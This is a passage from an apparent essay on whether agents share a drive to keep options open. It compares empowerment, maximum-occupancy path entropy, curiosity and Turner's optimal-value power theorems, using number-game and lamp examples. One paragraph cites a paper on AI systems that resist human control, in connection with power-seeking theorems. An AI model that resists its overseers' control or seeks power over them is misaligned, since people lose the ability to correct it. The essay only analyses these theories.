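An agent can cancel variety in disturbances only by varying its responses. Suppose the television shows a random number from 0 to 15, and the agent can lower it by 0, 1, 2 or 3 after seeing it. The agent can always bring the number to 0, 4, 8 or 12, but it can't guarantee fewer than four possible outcomes. The disturbances have 4 bits of variety and the responses have 2, so at least 2 bits remain. With 16 responses, the agent could make the television show the same number every time.

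Klyubin and colleagues mention the law as background to empowerment, as does Kiefer. It helps explain why adding control and noise gives a poor measure of options. An agent uses its responses to deal with disturbances, but state-path entropy adds the two together, so it rises whether the agent gains a new response or the world becomes harder to manage.

The law doesn't support MOP's reward for varied actions either. In the number game, a perfect regulator uses all four responses, but it picks exactly one for each number, so its action entropy in any given state is zero. MOP measures entropy within each state, so with β = 0 it would give this agent no reward, but would reward one that ignored the number and pressed at random. A MOP agent has a reason to regulate only if losing control would reduce its later choices, for example by killing it.

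Empowerment comes closer to what the law requires, because it counts the responses available to the agent rather than the ones it uses. If the agent can choose among four distinct results after seeing the number, its empowerment is 2 bits, but this has to be calculated after the number appears. If the agent had to choose its response beforehand, the random number would hide most of the effect, and its empowerment would be only about 0.19 bits. In the earlier example of the lamp and the coin toss, choosing beforehand leaves the agent with zero empowerment.

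Optimal value avoids this problem because an optimal policy can respond to each state as it arises. Turner and colleagues say their measure gives intuitive answers in some situations where empowerment doesn't. For random goals about the lamp alone, their measure would be 2/3 if the agent could see the coin before acting, and 1/2 if it couldn't.

### Curiosity, survival and a shared core

It is reasonable to leave curiosity out of the claim that the measures share one drive. Schmidhuber designed his reward to improve a model, so it may be unfair to ask whether it counts options. Learning often creates options, as at the lamp panel, but an agent can also learn a lot from a looping television it cannot influence. Without curiosity, the claim covers only empowerment and path entropy, which still treat noise differently.

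Far-sighted path-entropy agents avoid deadly noise, so in many dangerous worlds they behave much like empowered agents. But the ordinary noise room is safe, and a MOP agent with a positive β would stay there, even though the room is worth less than the control room for most goals.

The remaining argument for one shared drive is that three of the four objectives give control a weight of 1, so they have a common core even though they aren't identical. This explains why several of them produce similar behaviour on pendulums and in mazes, where noise is absent or much the same everywhere, and it would justify using whichever is easiest to calculate in those settings. But this core is already called empowerment, and giving control some value doesn't determine how an agent should trade it against noise.

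The claim predicts less about behaviour as it becomes broader. Kiefer writes that an agent stops keeping its options open to the extent that it commits to a goal. Klyubin and colleagues thought that a long enough horizon would cover such cases. A predator closing in on its prey gives up options for a while, but gains more by eating and living longer. Both descriptions are plausible, but if any horizon is allowed, almost any successful behaviour can count as keeping options open, and the principle no longer predicts when an agent should commit.

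Kiefer goes further, claiming that over the longest timescale all agents help to bring about a universe of maximum entropy, in which the boundaries between agents have disappeared. Entropy would then be highest when no agents were left to have options. So maximising entropy isn't the same as keeping options open, though it may well be a useful way to describe all these theories.

### Does keeping options open explain intelligence?

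Alexander Turner has raised a different objection, aimed at causal entropic forces. He thinks the theory gets the explanation backwards. Intelligent agents often keep their options open because this helps them achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that keeping options open produces intelligence.

Turner and colleagues proved theorems that support the first half of this. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the possibilities on the right include a copy of everything on the left, plus something more. They proved that going right is then optimal for more reward functions than going left. For example, if an agent can choose one of three lamps behind the left door or one of four behind the right, and the lamps' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best lamp is behind the right door with probability 4/7, or 57%. An agent that cared only about getting that lamp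 would often appear to be seeking options. Turner (2022) extended the theorems from optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions.

The copy has to preserve the probabilities of moving between states. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) uses the theorems to argue that helpers can give people more choices without knowing their goals. It summarises the result as showing that an optimal agent will choose the larger set of future states. The theorem shows only that this choice is more likely, and having more states isn't enough. The noise room has 16 states and the control room has 4, but the noise room contains no copy of the control room, because no button in the noise room has a guaranteed outcome. A helper that only counted reachable states could lead someone to the television.

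The theorems also describe tendencies across many goals, so they don't show that every goal gives an agent a reason to keep its options open. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems that resist human control, acknowledges this limit in its own use of the theorems. It also notes that power, as the theorems define it, is an agent's average attainable value, not the number of states it can reach. Gallow adds that more options can be a burden, because they take time to consider and having more than others can cause resentment.

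Turner's objection is strongest against arguments from behaviour. An agent that balances a pole or moves to the middle of a maze may have a drive to keep its options open, or it may have a goal that is easier to reach from that state, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. But the objection doesn't rule out a real drive. Turner finds it plausible that people have inherited a tendency to preserve their ability to achieve goals, and Klyubin and colleagues suggested that such a drive could guide an organism before evolution had given it more specific ones.

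If evolution did produce such a drive because it was useful for many goals, the goal averages suggest that an animal would gain little, and often lose, by preferring random outcomes it couldn't influence. The drive would therefore resemble empowerment, or MOP with a negative β, much more than a path entropy that counts every possible future.
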